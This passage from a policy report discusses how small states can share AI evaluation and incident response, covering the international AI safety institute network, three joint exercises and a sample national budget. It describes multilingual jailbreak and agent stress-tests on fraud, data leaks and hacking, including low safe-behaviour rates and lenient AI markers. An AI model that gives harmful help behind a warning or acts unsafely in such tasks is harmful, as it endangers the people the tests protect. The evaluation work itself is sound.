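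The ally's team would be least available when it was most needed. If an agent or an attacker hit thousands of organisations in several countries on the same day, every government would look after its own hospitals first. The American government might also be slow to share findings that embarrassed an American company, though there is no evidence that it held anything back in the Australian case.

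A foreign team also has no authority over domestic networks. It cannot order a power company to disconnect a system or access a ministry's servers without permission, and few governments would want it to. An ally can recommend these steps, but a domestic official has to order them. That official may need new legal powers, particularly over private companies, and parliament would have to grant them before an emergency.

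A government also needs someone at home who can answer an urgent call at any hour. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes five or six people, which may be more than a very small state wants to assign to AI alone. Most national cyber agencies already have a duty officer who could take these calls. Australia had staff on duty when OpenAI's email arrived, but the company had not sent it to them. Governments could avoid this by giving every leading developer the duty officer's phone number and getting a number in return. This costs almost nothing, and the main difficulty is keeping the numbers up to date.

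### The five questions applied to response

Responding to harm involves more public authority than testing does. Disconnecting a network, seizing a machine and compelling a witness to hand over evidence all require officials with legal powers. A contractor or an ally can advise those officials and do much of the technical work.

The need for secrecy is another reason to keep part of the work at home. Investigators learn how a ministry's systems are laid out and which flaws remain unfixed, information that would be valuable to any spy. A government might share it with a close ally during an emergency, but is unlikely to want to depend on doing so.

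Of the parties a government relies on after an incident, the developer is the most able to refuse help. It holds the transcripts and can shut the agent down, and a larger response team in Canberra or London would not change that. Governments should therefore negotiate duties for developers to notify them, preserve evidence and stop an agent on request, or put those duties in law for companies that sell in their markets. Governments can check some of a developer's account against their own server logs, but only if they have kept them. An agent's reasons for acting are harder to check, and an allied institute may be better able to judge them.

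Waiting for an emergency before building a response team is a poor option, because an emergency lasts hours or days, while legal powers and trusted contacts take months or years to establish. Most governments can start from their existing cyber agency and could add two or three people who can read an AI agent's transcript, know what to ask for, and have practised reaching a developer at night.

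## What can countries with small budgets share?

A small institute cannot test every model for every danger in every language its country's citizens speak. Since 2024, nine countries and the European Union have been trying to divide this work. Their joint tests give the best evidence so far of what one country can safely rely on another for.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). It was the latest of several bodies to drop "safety" from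 its name (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*).

The network now focuses on measuring what AI systems can do. This is narrower than safety and probably easier to agree on, since two institutes can share a scoring method even if their governments disagree about regulation. The members still have their own aims. In a February 2026 statement, NIST, the American standards agency, spoke of reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence".

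The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which members agree, including that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, publish enough for others to repeat it, and check its quality even when money is short. Five questions remain open, including how much to disclose when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. A small institute has the most to lose from that uncertainty because it depends on the details others publish.

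Sharing guidance on how to evaluate AI models costs little and requires no secret information. In July 2026 the network published guidance on tests that a computer can score without a person judging each answer. The guidance is for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Members also shared the work of writing a series of shorter guides. Canada's ISED wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?*, and the EU, France and Singapore contributed others.

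### Three joint exercises

The network has published three joint tests.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks | Who ran the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one test | Three public benchmarks | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Language exercise, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Requests involving crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks | Singapore, with Britain leading a separate cyber part |
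| Agent exercise, July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for cyber | 9 for fraud and data leaks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking puzzles | Singapore for fraud and leaks; Britain, the EU and Australia for cyber |

In the language exercise, institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. A separate AI model marked the answers, and people who knew each language marked them again. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest overall.

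The human and AI markers often disagreed, most of all in Japanese (18.9 per cent of answers) and Telugu (15 per cent). In these cases, the model had usually given a warning and then harmful help. In one prompt, the user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The AI marker accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human marker thought it encouraged the test.

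Local law also affected the marking. One prompt was supposed to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian markers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. A country that borrowed the prompt without checking its own law could have failed a model for giving a lawful answer.

The agent exercise gave two models tools and asked them to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of the fraud and data leak tasks and the other in about 23 per cent. The AI markers disagreed with human markers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the AI marker and the language. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human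 markers.

The same model scored higher in every language, so another country could reasonably have used that ranking. The scores themselves are less reliable, because they come from a single run with only 156 tasks per language. With that many tasks, a score of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

Findings about how to run a test may not carry over to other models either. Korea found that changing the randomness of a model's answers made no significant difference in the fraud and leak tasks, but more randomness made one of the two models noticeably worse in the cyber tests. Doubling the cyber agents' token limit to 5 million hardly helped them. AISI later found that the best models could complete far longer tasks with a limit of 50 million, so an institute that had adopted the old limit as a standard would have underestimated those models.

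A country can therefore reuse tasks and software, and often rankings, after fairly light checks. But before it relies on a score in its own language, someone who speaks that language should read a sample of the answers. This is affordable even if one person marks every answer. The full language set had 699 prompts, so two models would produce about 1,400 answers, which would take 70 hours to mark at three minutes each.

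### Taking part without being in charge

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the marking rules. There is no record that Kenya ran a model in any exercise or had a right to repeat the tests. Canada has no recorded runs either, so national income does not fully explain which members ran models.

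Both countries may have chosen these roles, and the published reports may leave out some of their work. A small institute may also be happy to let Singapore run the machines. The arrangement becomes a problem if the lead institute loses interest in testing for fraud in Kiswahili, or marks those tests badly. The AI markers in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people most likely to notice the errors had little control over the marking.

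Adan and colleagues recommend that each member get direct access to the models, lead at least one group of tasks, and be free to publish separately and keep using the materials. This should be fairly easy for open-weight models. Singapore's testing platform is free, and the datasets from the language exercise are public. The hardware need not be expensive either. One Ugandan organisation in the study needed only about 20 hours of high-end computing for its speech recognition research. Closed models are harder because the developer decides who gets access.

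### Agreements between two countries, and within the EU

AISI and Australia reached a bilateral agreement in May 2026. Two institutes can settle who may see a transcript, or who pays for a test, without waiting for eight other members. But AISI can share only the results it has, so it could not have given Australia pre-release results for Mythos 5.1 in September, because AISI had not been able to test the model.

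Small institutes can also borrow staff from other organisations in their own country. For the language exercise, Australia drew on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A government can get specialists this way without employing them permanently, if their usual employer can spare them.

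The EU has gone furthest in pooling AI safety capabilities, because its AI Office can demand access to a model on behalf of all 27 member states. The Commission has also committed to funding evaluation capacity by 2027. An EU country without an institute could rely on the AI Office for much of its general testing, though it would still need its own people for national security work, which the AI Act does not cover.

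How the Commission spends the money will matter as much as the amount. Permanent testers would be more useful than a larger number of one-off studies, because a team on a short contract can produce a good test but may be gone by the time the next model comes out. All twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied ran on grants, credits or other temporary support.

### Three strategies

Governments outside the United States and China have to decide how much to attempt themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that these governments negotiate guarantees of access, run some models on domestic computers, store open-weight models as a fallback, and share regional facilities that none could afford alone. For important services, they recommend using at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and regularly practicing the switch to an open-weight model.

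The strategy is attractive because no single layer has to work perfectly, but several layers could fail together. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that a dependent state's main supply and its fallback might then both be subject to American decisions. The state could still use copies it had already downloaded, but it might have trouble getting newer models. The full strategy is also too expensive for many countries, since the computers alone could cost tens of millions of dollars.

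A cheaper strategy is for a country to become very good at one scarce skill and trade it for the other capabilities it needs. New Zealand did something like this in the Five Eyes, and Kenya could do it with expertise in fraud carried out in African languages. People who tell middle powers to give up on training large models often recommend a broader version of this strategy, in which countries invest in what they already do well.

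*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's AI taskforce, challenges that advice with the example of South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in making steel. By 1981 the Bank was calling the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient producer. A country that specialises in its present strengths may miss the chance to build a better one. A speciality can also lose its value. Kenya, for example, will have less to trade if AI markers become reliable in Kiswahili.

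The most ambitious strategy is to build a frontier model, alone or with allies. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the June order cut off Fable 5, estimates that a joint project would cost about $500 billion over four years. This includes $275–300 billion for some three million chips and their data centres, and $65 billion for staff. The most likely founders would be the EU, Canada and Australia. Even this cost could be worth paying if countries' wealth and security depend on having the best models and the US government may withhold them at any time.

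Leicht does not expect it to happen. The United States could refuse to sell the chips, or tempt one member away with data centres and an exemption from export controls. He suggests committing most of the money and staff in advance so that no member could withdraw them, but governments would find that very hard to accept.

*Against Comparative Advantage* argues for a more modest option: national models that trail the frontier but are always available, and that give a country more leverage when it bargains for better ones. Leicht thinks such models fail as an answer to a lockout, because a second-best model will not protect anyone if the frontier is closed, and countries can simply import the best if it is open. This overlooks temporary losses of access, like the three-week one in June, when a weaker model would be useful. However, a downloaded open-weight model would also be useful then, and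 it costs far less. A government with its own model would also still have to test everyone else's.

### Why pooling fails

Members of a pool can share software, training and general tasks, and keep the sensitive tests separate. They cannot share everything, because originator control may stop them from passing on an ally's material, and no government wants to give nine others a list of the weak points in its power grid.

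If the group can publish only when everyone agrees, each member has a veto. A country might use it to protect a company at home or to avoid annoying the US government. Even without a veto, joint reports can leave out details a ministry needs. The network's language report named the two models but not which one did worse, so a ministry choosing between them would have learned little. Members should be free to publish their own results if the group cannot agree.

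Pooling also fails if it does not reduce the number of tests. If ten institutes each ask a developer for early access, a contract and an engineer to answer questions, the developer may reasonably refuse most of them. One institute could run the common tests for everyone and include tasks the others send. The others would depend on that institute, so it should have to give them the test transcripts.

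Too little duplication is also dangerous. In the cyber part of the agent exercise, Britain, the EU and Australia all used the same two public benchmarks. One task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. In another task, both models failed all ten attempts, and the test machine had been unable to download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Seah and colleagues found these faults by examining the transcripts. Otherwise, the three institutes could have agreed on a score that was too low.

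Suppose three institutes each have a one in five chance of missing a dangerous ability. All three will miss it in only one case in 125 if their tests are independent, but in one case in five if they use the same faulty test. Institutes that pool their testing would therefore do well to repeat a small sample of each test to catch mistakes and spend the rest of their effort on different tests.

### A country with £5 million a year

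A hypothetical country of six million people has its own language, no frontier developer and £5 million a year for AI oversight. That is about 8 per cent of AISI's budget, and well below the tens of millions of dollars that Woodward and Rogoyski suggest for independent testing and training skilled staff. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Item | People | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who design tasks, run some tests and judge results | 8 | £1.6 million |
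| Incident staff, based in the national cyber agency | 3 | £0.6 million |
| Engineers for computers and security | 2 | £0.4 million |
| Director, lawyer and administrator | 3 | £0.45 million |
| One tester on loan to an allied institute | 1 | £0.25 million |
| Rented computers and fees for using closed models | – | £0.6 million |
| Tests bought from private evaluators | – | £0.7 million |
| Reserve for a serious incident or an urgent test | – | £0.4 million |
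| **Total** | **17** | **£5 million** |

At an assumed £4 an hour for each accelerator, about £280,000 of the computing budget would rent a server with eight of them for a year, and a suitable one could run Kimi K3. The remaining £320,000 would pay for nearly 5,000 long attempts with a closed model at about $85 each, which would produce far more transcripts than the institute's staff could read.

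| Work | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Deciding which national services are most at risk | Its own staff, with the operators of those services |
| Tests in the national language | Its own staff, who also offer them to partners |
| Tests based on weaknesses in its own networks | Its own staff, on isolated machines |
| General tests of open-weight models | Partners, with its own staff repeating a sample |
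| Tests of closed models before release | An allied institute or the developer's auditor |
| Tests for biological and nuclear weapons knowledge | An allied government |
| Interpretability | Allied institutes and universities |
| Answering an urgent call and advising ministers | Its own staff |

The country has to offer something in return. Its language tests are an obvious start, because no partner can easily write them, but a large institute may have little interest in a language with six million speakers. The country could add a speciality based on an industry it knows well, such as shipping or hydroelectric power. Two or three of the eight testers could work on this part of the year. More than that would leave too few people to check what the partners send.

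Staff costs are the most uncertain part of the budget. If the thirteen testers, incident staff and engineers based in the country cost £250,000 each instead of £200,000, the institute would need another £650,000, nearly everything it had planned to spend on private evaluators. Losing two testers in the same month would remove a quarter of the domestic testing team. The institute could prepare by agreeing with a neighbouring country to lend each other staff, and by making sure at least two people know how to run each important test.
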